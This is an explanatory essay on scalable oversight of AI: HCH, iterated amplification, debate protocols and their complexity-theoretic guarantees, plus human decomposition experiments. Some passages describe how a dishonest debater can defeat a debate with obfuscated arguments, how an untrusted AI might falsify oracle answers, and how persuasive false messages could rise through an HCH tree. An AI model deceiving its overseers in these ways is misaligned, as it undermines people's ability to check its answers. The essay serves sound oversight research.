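In every strategy so far, H looks up rules in a list. No step uses anything that a person knows and a program doesn't, but in the transit example the person was there to decide which risks the city should accept. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, introduced the comparison with complexity classes. It explicitly replaces "fuzzy humans" with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm to "gain intuition".

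The alternative is to treat the person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers a question in one step. A program then consists of ordinary steps plus calls to the oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. The program calls the oracle to decide whether a study has a clear flaw.

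Recursive question answering can also simulate a machine with an oracle. Suppose the machine T has steps at which it writes a question on its tape and receives a judgement. In weak HCH with the tape in the question, the copy of H who reaches such a step reads the question from the tape and answers it. In the cell-by-cell version, that copy first asks for the cells that contain the question, which works if the question is short enough. But many copies will face the same judgement, and the simulation fails unless they all give the same answer. Storing the first answer would ensure that they do, but it would mean relying on one person's opinion.

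A result *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. Some of the most famous results in complexity theory don't. For example, in an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim, and a single prover can do this for every problem in PSPACE. The proof of this result rewrites the problem as equations between polynomials and tests them at random points. This method fails when the oracle is a person's judgement, because a person can judge whether a study is flawed, but their judgement isn't defined at a point halfway between two studies. The result does hold with an oracle if two provers argue against each other. Debate then amounts to a game in which the players take turns choosing moves and the judge evaluates the final position, and the judge can consult an oracle to do this without changing the result.

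*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as saying that "an interactive proof result must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. Satisfying this rule of thumb is not enough, because a shared oracle represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI's own intuitions.

### Debate with few human judgements

Since human judgements are slow and expensive, the number of calls to the oracle matters more than the class of problems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that keep this number constant however long the computation is. "Doubly efficient" means that the judge does little work and that the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The simplest protocol has three steps:

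1. Debater A carries out the plan and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever the plan calls for judgement.
2. Debater B points to one step that B considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, with at most one question to a person.

An honest B will find any mistake A made, and if A made none, B has no mistake to point to. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps. The judge must be able to read selected parts of the transcript, which is a form of cross-examination.

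Without that ability, A can state the situation halfway through the computation, and B chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains. The same halving made the tree of copies shallower, but a debate follows only one branch at each level, while amplification needs the answers from both. For 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the judge sees a hundred halvings, while the tree has about 2¹⁰¹ calls. The honest debaters still have to know what happens at every step, so debate reduces only what the judge has to read.

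People don't always agree, so the main theorem allows an oracle that answers at random with fixed probabilities. Debater A states the probability that a person would say the study is flawed, for example ¾, and the two debaters jointly generate a random number to determine which answer the computation uses. If B disputes the figure, the judge puts the question to many people and compares their answers with it. K measures how sensitive the result is to the oracle's probabilities. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The judge needs on the order of K² judgements, so for a computation of T steps the method only helps when K is well below √T, but K can be as large as T.

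The constant can also be large. With K = 1, the protocol as printed calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, and A loses if the sampled frequency is off by 1/600 or more. The theorem only needs some constant to exist, and a smaller one may well do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, mainly to learn Lean. They advise readers to trust the constants in the Lean proof, which differ from the printed ones. The Lean proof makes the theorem very secure, but it doesn't show that people's judgements behave like independent draws with fixed probabilities, or that an AI can predict them as accurately as the protocol requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of oracles that are wrong about some questions as an open problem.

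Later work also measures how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit with s logic gates computes the answer, the judge can settle a debate about it by reading log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is 23 bits, most of which only identify the disputed gate. The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so the result bounds only the judge's effort.

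Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and ask what a single untrusted AI can prove. Earlier work had established that it cannot prove everything, because if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. But a few checks are enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. To change the result, the AI must falsify more than that fraction. If it falsifies 1% of the answers, 300 random checks will miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The difficult part of the proof is making sure that the AI cannot choose its false answers after seeing what the verifier will check. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also relies on robustness to avoid needing a second prover.

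Whoever decomposes a task partly controls how robust the answer is to wrong subanswers. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people. Multiplying 351 by 5019 is not robust, because one wrong subanswer makes the total wrong. A verdict on a transit design may be quite robust, unless most of its estimates depend on a single one.

### Can a physical machine get there?

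One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that the existing safety arguments for HCH and debate don't show that any system people could actually train would be safe. The commenter reasoned that these arguments are about the methods' optimum, where they would solve problems outside P. Nobody can build a machine that does this in practice, so nobody can build one that reaches the optimum.

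The argument assumes that P and PSPACE are different, which nobody has proved. The later result does not need this assumption for weak HCH. P and EXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time model can match weak HCH on every question.

One reply was that the classes are only an analogy. A person can solve small instances of problems thought to lie outside P, such as a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is in P. If P stands for "what people can do", the premise becomes that no machine can solve problems people can't, which is much harder to believe. The objector answered that Hubinger's proofs take P literally, since they need H to carry out steps that are not typical of human thinking. The objector seems to be right about the proofs, but the reply also seems right that their results can apply to people only by analogy.

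Hubinger accepted that arguments about the optimum don't automatically carry over to real models, but he didn't think this counted against the methods. In his view, researchers would have to find guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. The reader who had called the classes an analogy still found proofs about the optimum worthwhile. He compared them to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, on the grounds that an algorithm that provably works under ideal conditions deserves more trust, even though those conditions never hold.

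Complexity classes also fail to capture much of what makes a task hard. Estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine may be a problem in P for which nobody has yet written a good program. An AI that wrote one would be very useful even though the problem is in P. Hubinger's theorems don't establish whether decomposition would help people with such a task.

The strategies themselves are a further reason for caution. Yudkowsky worried that many not-so-bright agents could become powerful only by running the code of an AI that none of them understood. The copies of H in Hubinger's proofs do this when they apply the rules of T without knowing what T is for, and they would do the same for a machine designed to deceive them. The proofs therefore support the claim that amplification can be capable, but not that a capable version would keep the good judgement of the people in it. The argument for debate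 is closer to how its supporters expect it to work, since two debaters would narrow a disagreement down to a point that someone can check.

The protocols in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* require that people could judge every step of the computation. To answer the objection that some AI reasoning has no such steps, Brown-Cohen and Irving appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The AI's reasoning and the person's judgement are both computations, so there should be a version that is only polynomially longer and whose steps people can judge.

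They concede that polynomially longer reasoning may still be far too long. If the length is squared, a million steps of the AI's own reasoning become a trillion steps that a person could judge. They tried to avoid writing out every step by having the debaters expand only the disputed one, but a dishonest debater can defeat this with an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Steps obtained by simulation may also be like those in Dai's translation example, where each person does the job of one transistor. A person could confirm any one of these steps without learning anything about whether the translation is good.

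## Which questions can be decomposed, and whether a person would find the decomposition

The copies of H in Hubinger's proofs never have to think of a subquestion, because the rules of T determine what each copy asks. A person choosing between transit designs has no such rules. Decomposition can fail because no set of easy subquestions leads to the answer, or because the person doesn't think of one that does.

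### Statements, explanations and difficulty

Rafael Harth proposed a formalism that separates these two failures. A *Cognition Space* describes one person with a set S of everything the person would count as a statement and a function d that gives each statement a positive number as its difficulty. A statement's difficulty is how hard it is for that person to verify that it is true. A statement such as "There are infinitely many prime numbers" can be easy to understand but very difficult to verify.

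An *explanation* for a statement s is a list of other statements, s₁ to sₙ, followed by an *implication statement* that reads "s₁ to sₙ together imply s". For the prime numbers, one explanation has two items:

- Given any finite set of primes, one can construct a prime that isn't in the set.
- The previous statement implies that there are infinitely many primes.

The first item needs its own explanation. If you multiply all the primes in the set and add 1, dividing the result by any prime in the set leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must lie outside the set. For example, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 give 30,031, which is 59 × 509.

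Because the implication is on the list, anyone who doubts s must doubt at least one item. Harth treats implications as ordinary statements that people can dispute and explain further, since there is no sharp line between implications and other statements. For example, the truth about primes follows from the axioms of set theory, so one could say that the whole argument consists of implications. Even a short statement can be very difficult if it needs context. A person who doesn't know which number and which set are meant can't understand "Its prime factors must lie outside the set."

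A *path* starts at an answer, goes to one statement in its explanation, then to one statement in that statement's explanation, and so on until it reaches a statement with no further explanation. The difficulty of a path is the difficulty of its last statement.

### What debate needs and what HCH needs

Harth's idealised debate is a game about such paths. The first debater gives an answer and an explanation. The second picks one statement from the explanation, and the first either explains that statement or ends the game. The judge then tries to verify the last statement picked. The first debater wins only if the judge is confident that it is true, so a judge who thinks it is 80% likely to be true decides for the second.

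Suppose that both debaters play perfectly and the first is honest. The first can fix all explanations in advance, which gives a tree T, and the second will choose the hardest path p through it. If 1 is the difficulty of the hardest statement that the judge can verify, the honest debater wins when

```
min over T of (max over p in T of d(p)) ≤ 1
```

Debate relies on the hypothesis that this holds for the correct answer to every question of interest. Harth proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to one that doesn't mention the debaters. It uses a set of statements that starts with those the judge can verify directly. Each step adds every statement that has an explanation made up entirely of statements already in the set. Debate can handle exactly the answers that are eventually added to the set or were in it from the start.

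This result assumes perfect players. A weaker first debater may miss the best explanation. A weaker second debater may miss the statement the judge would have doubted, or may know that an argument has a flaw but be unable to locate it. A reader of Harth's work also objected that the judge has to be very strict, which suits mathematics but little else. For example, no judge can be certain of a forecast of a tram line's ridership.

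For HCH, the corresponding hypothesis is simply that HCH answers every question of interest correctly. Harth tried to state it more informatively and gave up. In debate the person acts only at the end, but in HCH the person chooses every decomposition, so a formula that omits this choice cannot describe HCH. Because the two schemes need different hypotheses, Harth objects to the common phrase "the Factored Cognition Hypothesis".

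An honest debater already knows the answer and looks for the clearest way to demonstrate it, while a person in an HCH tree has to work the answer out. For a question such as 987 × 123, both may produce the same subquestions. But when asked whether there are infinitely many primes, someone who has never seen the proof may not think to ask whether any finite set of primes can be used to find a prime outside it.

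### An easy explanation that random search misses

Harth illustrates the difference with a small Cognition Space. The correct answer, s₀, has n possible explanations. Each consists of one statement and the implication from that statement to s₀. In one explanation, both parts have difficulty 1. Every other statement in the space has difficulty 10¹⁰⁰. A person in the HCH tree can look at 100 explanations drawn at random, and derives s₀ if one has a total difficulty of at most 100.

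With n = 10,000, the person has a 1% chance of finding the easy explanation, whose total difficulty is 2. With a million explanations, the chance is 0.01%. Debate does equally well in both cases, because the first debater goes straight to the easy explanation and the judge has to evaluate a statement of difficulty 1.

The person in this example could have a hundred helpers each look at a different hundred of the 10,000 explanations. Harth doesn't count this kind of brute force, on the grounds that a decomposition should make a question simpler, but the alignment researcher Rohin Shah sees no reason to exclude it. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree with 99 levels below the top contains about 10³⁰ people, and amplification adds roughly one level per round. Shah guesses that imperfect distillation might require a hundred times as many rounds, which still seems feasible to him. He doesn't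 expect the reasoning at that scale to look like one person's.

Whether brute force succeeds depends on how many levels deep the explanations go. Suppose that every question has 10,000 candidate explanations, and that each candidate contains two statements that need explaining in the same way. Trying everything then multiplies the work by 20,000 at each level, so 10³⁰ people can search about seven levels. Storing answers would allow a deeper search wherever the same statement comes up repeatedly. The search also requires that somebody can list the candidates and that people recognise a good one when they see it, both of which the toy example assumes.

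### How much an hour of questions is worth

Harth has another reason to doubt that people in an HCH tree would find good decompositions. He compares a person at the top of the tree, who has one hour, with someone who thinks alone about the same problem for a hundred years. Both split the problem, as even a person working out 12 × 17 in their head does by first thinking of 10 × 17 and 2 × 17. But the person who thinks for a century can alternate between asking and answering millions of times, and each answer can improve the next question.

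In Harth's model, every answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction c of what they already understand, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If someone in the tree asks 60 questions in the hour and gains 10% from each, their understanding grows about 300-fold. If the solitary thinker gains only 0.01% from each question but asks a million of them, their understanding grows by a factor of about 10⁴³. Real progress is far more erratic, as Harth says, but the model suggests that some questions are too hard for HCH, because an hour is too short to build up the necessary understanding even if every helper answers perfectly.

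The person could ask a helper which question to ask next. Harth thinks this would not help much, because finding the right questions is about as hard as solving the problem. Some of Harth's own early subquestions were unhelpful, which Harth discovered only by trying to answer them.

The model leaves out the option of handing the problem over. Near the end of the hour, the person can write down what they have understood and ask a helper to continue from the notes, and the helper can later do the same. This removes the fixed limit on the number of questions, so the argument depends on how much understanding is lost at each handoff. Harth thinks a lot is lost. A helper may discover something that matters for the whole problem but leave it out of the reply because nobody asked about it, and skills that take thousands of examples to acquire can't be conveyed in notes. Harth concludes that HCH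 would probably not become superintelligent without brute force, but is cautiously optimistic about debate, which avoids these difficulties because the debaters supply the decomposition.

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano had asked a similar question about iterated amplification as a whole, which is what repeated rounds can achieve from a given start. *Capability Amplification* defines *reachability* for a class 𝒜 of policies that developers can implement efficiently, such as all neural networks with ten layers. A ⪰ B means that developers would be no less content with A than with B, whatever circumstances they expect to meet, and A⁺ is the amplified version of A. Then C is reachable from A if

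- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- some policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from the trivial policy ∅.

In this notation, an obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into 𝓛 and 𝓗 such that A⁺ ⪰ C does not hold for any A in 𝓛 and C in 𝓗. An obstruction exists whenever some policy is unreachable from ∅, because 𝓛 can contain ∅ and everything reachable from it, and 𝓗 the rest. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 could match a policy in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable and would belong in 𝓛. Christiano therefore suggests both designing amplification procedures that reach more policies and looking for obstructions to prove that no others are reachable.

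One commenter, Chris Leong, doubted that the definition was useful. The definition allows developers to replace A⁺ with any policy that is no better, and a worse policy may amplify better. For instance, a model that gives long, thorough answers may be preferable on its own but a poor helper, because H runs out of time reading them. Reachability therefore guarantees only that some chain of policies leads to C. Like Harth's condition for debate, it leaves open how anyone would find the route.

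### What no copy of the person can learn in a day

Christiano proves that an obstruction exists in an artificial case. In this case, a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits. The only way to learn the value of f for a string is to read the string to the person at one digit per second and have them give the value. Amplification gives the person N seconds, which is 86,400 if they have a day.

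Let 𝓛 contain every policy that a computer could carry out with a table of f for strings of up to N digits. Amplifying such a policy combines it with N seconds of the person's work. The table is enough to carry out the policy and to reproduce anything the person could say about f in that time, so the amplified policy stays in 𝓛 however often the process repeats. But the table contains no information about f for any string of N + 1 digits.

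The example depends on f being random. If f gave 1 for strings with an odd number of ones, one copy of the person could handle the first half of a long string, another could handle the second half, and a third could combine their answers. When f is random, knowing its values for the two halves doesn't help to predict its value for the whole string.

How much this matters depends on what f contains. If f is noise, any other random digits would do as well. But f could also encode facts about the person's values that take longer than a day to discover. Christiano considers this tolerable, because a system could still understand that people don't want anything terrible to happen, want to stay in control, and don't want to fall behind competitors, and it could learn the rest later. A commenter replied that a system with a crude idea of what counts as terrible could do catastrophic harm in the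 meantime, since computers act faster than people can respond. Christiano thinks the worst case is that f encodes something about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because systems without f might then lose out to systems that have it.

A more realistic case is a textbook on general relativity, written by copies of someone who has one day and has never encountered calculus. The obvious approaches require at least one copy to understand the theory, but this person may be unable to learn it in a day, whatever they read or hear. If so, the understanding would have to be spread over many copies, who would somehow have to write sentences that explain the theory correctly. Nobody has proved that they can't, and Christiano later guessed that a ten-level tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, which implies that they could.

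Christiano considers such concepts, slightly too complicated for any one copy, the most interesting obstacle to study with people. He suggests, as a possibly easier version, having people quickly evaluate arguments made by experts. He thinks the apparent gap in difficulty between evaluating an argument and finding one is probably superficial, since a group that can evaluate arguments can use that ability to build them. Harth disagrees and thinks this gap separates debate from HCH. Which of them is right depends on whether people can recognise a promising partial argument. A group that can tell which of two half-finished proofs is more promising can work its way towards a complete one. In Harth's toy example, nothing about the 9,999 bad explanations indicates where the good one is, so being able to evaluate them doesn't speed up the search.

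### The evidence from organisations

Christiano and colleagues cited human organisations in support of their key assumption, while John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks organisations are evidence against it. He accepts that some problems split well, such as those handled by assembly lines and by competitive markets in which one supplier's product can replace another's. But aligning AI by decomposition involves a great many subproblems, and one that nobody can split may be enough to spoil the result. If 500 subproblems each had an independent 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that all of them did would be below 1%.

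Wentworth draws evidence from ordinary work, such as a business owner who knows what they want from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to get a much better contract than the pair would. The same goes for a product designer who can't write code and an engineer who doesn't understand what the designer wants. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and Wentworth sees no good general solution. An engineer who agreed described teams of ten whose members constantly had to explain things to each other until their understanding of the task largely overlapped. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which only someone who understood both would notice. The engineer said that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

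Wei Dai replied that members of real organisations have different interests and their labour is expensive, whereas HCH consists of copies of one person and can use as many as it likes. According to Dai, economic theories of why firms exist and why markets fail all assume that the participants want different things, and most of the inefficiency would disappear if they wanted the same things. Dai is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but asked why shared goals and free labour would not be enough to overcome the problems of real organisations.

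Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people still have plenty of coordination problems, even though their members mostly share a goal. They still have to work out whose contribution led to a success or a failure, which economists call *credit assignment*. Another participant gave the example of a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, whose residents spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could take risks as long as they paid the house one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. Although they trusted each other completely, the price saved them a lot of work, because nobody had to find out how much a given risk mattered to everyone else. Dai conceded the point about information but noted that HCH has unlimited labour for such detailed work.

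Wentworth also worries about which messages reach the top of the tree. A helper far down might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a persuasive argument. If one helper in a million did this in a tree of 10³⁰ people, there would be 10²⁴ such messages. Everyone who receives several of them has to decide which to pass on, so the most persuasive will tend to reach the top, true or not. This is another way for something like the "universal answer" to take over, even if nobody intends it and the questions are well-founded. One participant suggested that the risk would be smaller if people could run experiments to test what they are told, and Wentworth was more optimistic about that version.

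Shah replied that a company has to train every employee in its procedures, so a larger company spends more on training. Copies of one AI can all use the same procedure, and designing it takes the same effort for ten copies as for 10³⁰, so developers can justify a very elaborate one. Wentworth found this convincing, but said that proposals should then give such procedures a much larger role, and that researchers should already be testing them on people. Shah also expects an enormous tree to have strategies that no human organisation has, whereas Wentworth observes that organisations get worse as they grow and sees no particular reason why this should reverse.

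Much of the evidence from companies concerns waste, which a single round of amplification can tolerate. For example, Wentworth's owner and lawyer will presumably write a better contract together than either would alone. Repeated rounds require more, and the engineer's experience with the laser matters more there than the contract, because the solution depended on one person seeing two parts of the problem at once.

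### Supervising tasks that nobody has split

More recent work hasn't settled which tasks people can decompose. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of how language models use extra computation, finds that decompositions designed by people suit tasks with known processes, such as software development, which people have long divided into design, coding, code completion, review and testing. With a fixed list like this, the model doesn't have to plan the steps and its results are more consistent, but the list can't adapt to a particular input. A person with fifteen minutes can use these stages if they already know them, but probably couldn't invent them in that time, because they reflect years of experience.

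Shi and colleagues noted in October 2026 that some tasks don't divide cleanly, that subtasks go wrong when they are vague or lose their context, and that which tasks can usefully be decomposed is still an open question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a selective approach like the one in their Gemini trial, where people receive only the subtasks on which the model has low confidence. This depends on the model's confidence being lower when it is likely to be wrong.

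Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divide the checking of a task among specialists without dividing the task itself. They consider multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often rule out a heart condition. For each question, the method picks an option at random and asks the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. A "yes" gives the right answer, and a "no" eliminates one option.

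The exclusions are enough to estimate A, the proportion of questions that an AI gets right. When the AI is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and the excluded one is equally likely to be any of them, so the AI avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). The proportion q of questions on which the AI avoids the excluded option is therefore

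q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2). If there are four options and the AI avoids the excluded one 90% of the time, it is right 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the time.

An exclusion carries less information than an answer. Matching the precision of one full answer takes about 3.9 exclusions with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 with sixteen options and an accuracy of 20%. On MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark, the complete set of answers put a small OpenAI model's accuracy at 78.0%. Exclusions for 300 questions gave an average of 77.0% across three runs, but with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Combining full answers with more exclusions gave 78.0% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.6 points.

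Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as a score for programs that search for better ways to organise AI agents. On three benchmarks, the resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones. In all these experiments, the exclusions came from the benchmarks' known answers, so the results confirm the arithmetic but are little evidence of how reliable real specialists would be. The formula also magnifies errors. If specialists' mistakes shift q by one percentage point, the estimate of A moves by three points with four options and by fifteen points with sixteen options.

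Yin and colleagues contrast their method with iterated amplification, presenting it as a way to handle tasks that are hard to decompose. It can't replace amplification, though, because it measures how often an AI is right over many questions without showing which answer to a given question is correct. It also needs at least three possible answers, so it doesn't work for the choice between two transit designs, where anyone who could exclude one would already have answered the question.

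For open-ended problems, Yin and colleagues suggest turning the question into a list of options. For example, if a large program has a fault of unknown origin, each engineer can say whether it lies in the part they are responsible for. But someone has to list the parts first, and if the fault comes from how two parts interact, every engineer may correctly say that it isn't in theirs.

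## Experiments on how people decompose questions and tasks

Part of the disagreement between Harth, Wentworth and Shah is about how well people can divide up a task, which experiments can test directly. The experiments so far have been spread very unevenly across splitting questions, combining answers and checking other people's steps.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) studies how people check arguments. In each trial, an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a *claim tree* to support the claim, even if it was false. A second expert who had also read the review added rebuttals, which had to be quotations from the review.

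A tree of depth 0 is just the claim. Depth 1 adds quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rests on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. A judge saw only one step of the tree, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and did not see the review. The judge then estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true given that evidence. For the step from the subclaims to the main claim, the judge had to assume the subclaims were true.

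At least four judges rated each step. Ought took a chosen percentile of their ratings (the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%) and counted the step as valid if the result was above a threshold. A claim passed only if every step in its tree was valid, so a single weak step was enough to reject it. The 2,722 judgements led to these results:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
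|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The experts built 51 trees, but only 49 had enough judgements for every step, which is why the last row has smaller totals.

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data. It chose them separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 2, this meant the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so in effect a claim passed if the most sceptical judge of every step gave it more than 23%. Three other pairs of settings gave accuracies between 0.55 and 0.67, and rejecting every claim would give 0.51. With about fifty trees, each accuracy has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The method gave 33 correct verdicts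 out of 51 at depth 1 and 34 out of 49 at depth 2. Ought concludes that the method can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but does not conclude that depth 2 is better than depth 1.

### What the judges could not see

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, which produced nine false positives (false claims that passed) and twelve false negatives. In eight of the nine false positives, the judges failed to notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. Ought also blamed overly complex steps for eight of the nine.

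One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with quotations calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had already graduated from college, but the evidence for this was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the rebuttal was limited to 200. In another tree, the claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic view of history had spread. All four subclaims sounded relevant, and the second expert could not point out the gap between them and the claim, because no quotation could show that something was missing.

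Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false negatives. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, a reviewer may never say that a film is good but describe its heroine's bad day so sympathetically that the whole paragraph conveys approval, even though each sentence alone is weak evidence of the film's quality.

A bounded workspace can therefore leave out the passage that would change how a person reads the rest. It can also break up evidence that has to be read as a whole, which is the problem Wei Dai raised about translation. Ought proposes more levels of decomposition to handle indirect evidence, and this might help. More levels are less certain to help with missing evidence, since someone must first notice that it is missing.

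The judges also had fewer options than H. They could only reply, whereas H can ask "How old are the activists?" and get an answer from a helper who has the review. This part of the test is harder than iterated amplification would be. But the experts' task was easier, because they had read the review and knew the truth before they split up the argument. That makes the test closer to Harth's account of debate than to HCH.

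Judges of the same step often disagreed widely, and their average rating was usually above 50% even when the claim was false. A system that reused the first judge's answer, as Patchwork does, would have depended heavily on who judged first. Ought suggests clearer instructions and a simpler task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic. The results are also limited because Ought's employees wrote the claims and had instructions to pick ones that a depth-2 tree would support well.

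Owain Evans (2020) linked to the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked why Ought had announced further experiments but apparently never reported any.

### Programmers in relay

In 2018, Ought ran experiments in which people did the splitting and combining themselves. One of them, *Relay*, led by Ben Goldhaber, tested Ought's procedure without a tree of subquestions. A programmer worked on a puzzle from the website Project Euler for ten minutes and then left, and the next programmer continued from the code and a shared document of notes. Participants did not have to write subquestions, because the aim was to see which strategies they would come up with.

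The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts on 40 problems, spent about 47 hours on them in total, and solved four. This result is weaker evidence about decomposition than it seems. The average problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes, and fifteen received at most four turns. The organisers estimated that one person would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, which means many chains ended before a single programmer would have finished. Some participants could not have solved the problems alone either, and nobody measured how the same people did without the relay.

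The failures are more informative. The longest failed chain involved 41 people and nearly seven hours of work. They made a lot of progress, but one line of code handled a first digit incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last person finished. Finding it would have required understanding both the problem and the code, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Another participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. Relay limited each person's time but not the size of the workspace, so the notes could grow until nobody could use them.

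Participants made progress most easily when someone had left them a self-contained job. One group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and the next programmer could write it in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. People arrived at something like a subquestion, although the rules didn't call for one. Ought found that participants usually needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and set up the next person's work.

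Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions with *Mosaic*, a web application that does enforce a tree of questions. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Almost all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. In most sessions, people had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

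Ought drew lessons for the design of H. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting what each workspace could read and write, for example to 400 characters. The participants also needed shared norms, such as whether to return time they couldn't use well or spend it all. Ought was confident they could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

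### Recording how people split a question

Research on question answering has produced much more data. *BREAK It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) introduced Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR), a notation that records a decomposition as a sequence of steps in simple English. Each step corresponds to one of thirteen operators, such as selecting, filtering or counting things, or comparing numbers, and may refer to the result of an earlier step by its number. Every operator has a typed signature, as H does.

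Take the question "Who are the authors who have more than 500 papers?" Suppose there are only two authors, Ann with 620 papers and Ben with 480, and they have never written one together:

| Step | Operator | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Return authors | Select | phrase → entities | Ann, Ben |
| 2. Return papers of #1 | Project | phrase, entities → objects | 1,100 papers |
| 3. Return the number of #2 for each #1 | Group | "number of", objects, entities → numbers | 620 for Ann, 480 for Ben |
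| 4. Return #1 where #3 is more than 500 | Comparative | entities, numbers, "more than", 500 → entities | Ann |

The marks #1 and #2 work much like Ought's pointers. A person using QDMR has to write the whole plan in advance, but these references avoid the large number of questions that fixed plans can require. The card example took a person 111 questions without references, but it takes only three steps with them: turning over the first card, using #1 to find and turn over the second, and using #1 and #2 to find and turn over the third.

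Wolfson and colleagues paid 64 crowd workers 40 cents per question to write 83,978 decompositions of questions about databases, images and texts. The workers had passed a qualifying test and saw only the question, not the data. Reviewers who had written the guidelines checked 500 of the decompositions and judged 97.4% correct. Workers split questions in different ways. For flights from Atlanta to Baltimore on a Thursday, one decomposition has five steps, and another has three because it puts both cities into the first step. Workers also had some trouble with superlatives. For "the biggest sphere", a worker might write one step instead of first asking for the sizes and then for the highest.

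The success rate depends a lot on what the notation leaves out. Workers could use only words from the question, 66 common words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps. For "What is 351 × 5019?", they could write a single multiplication step but could not split 351 into 300 + 50 + 1, because the number 300 does not appear in the question. Nor could they ask how many people will use a transit design if the question is only which design is more useful. Harth considers it hard to find a helpful statement that is not mentioned in the question, and the format rules this out.

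QDMR also cannot choose the next step according to an earlier answer, or repeat a step until some condition holds. It assumes an idealised database that contains every entity and relation in the question. Answers can't be uncertain or disputed, and the operators fix how to combine them. QDMR therefore cannot represent a person's judgement about which risks a city should accept. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) explains that the data include correct answers only for the original question, not for the intermediate steps.

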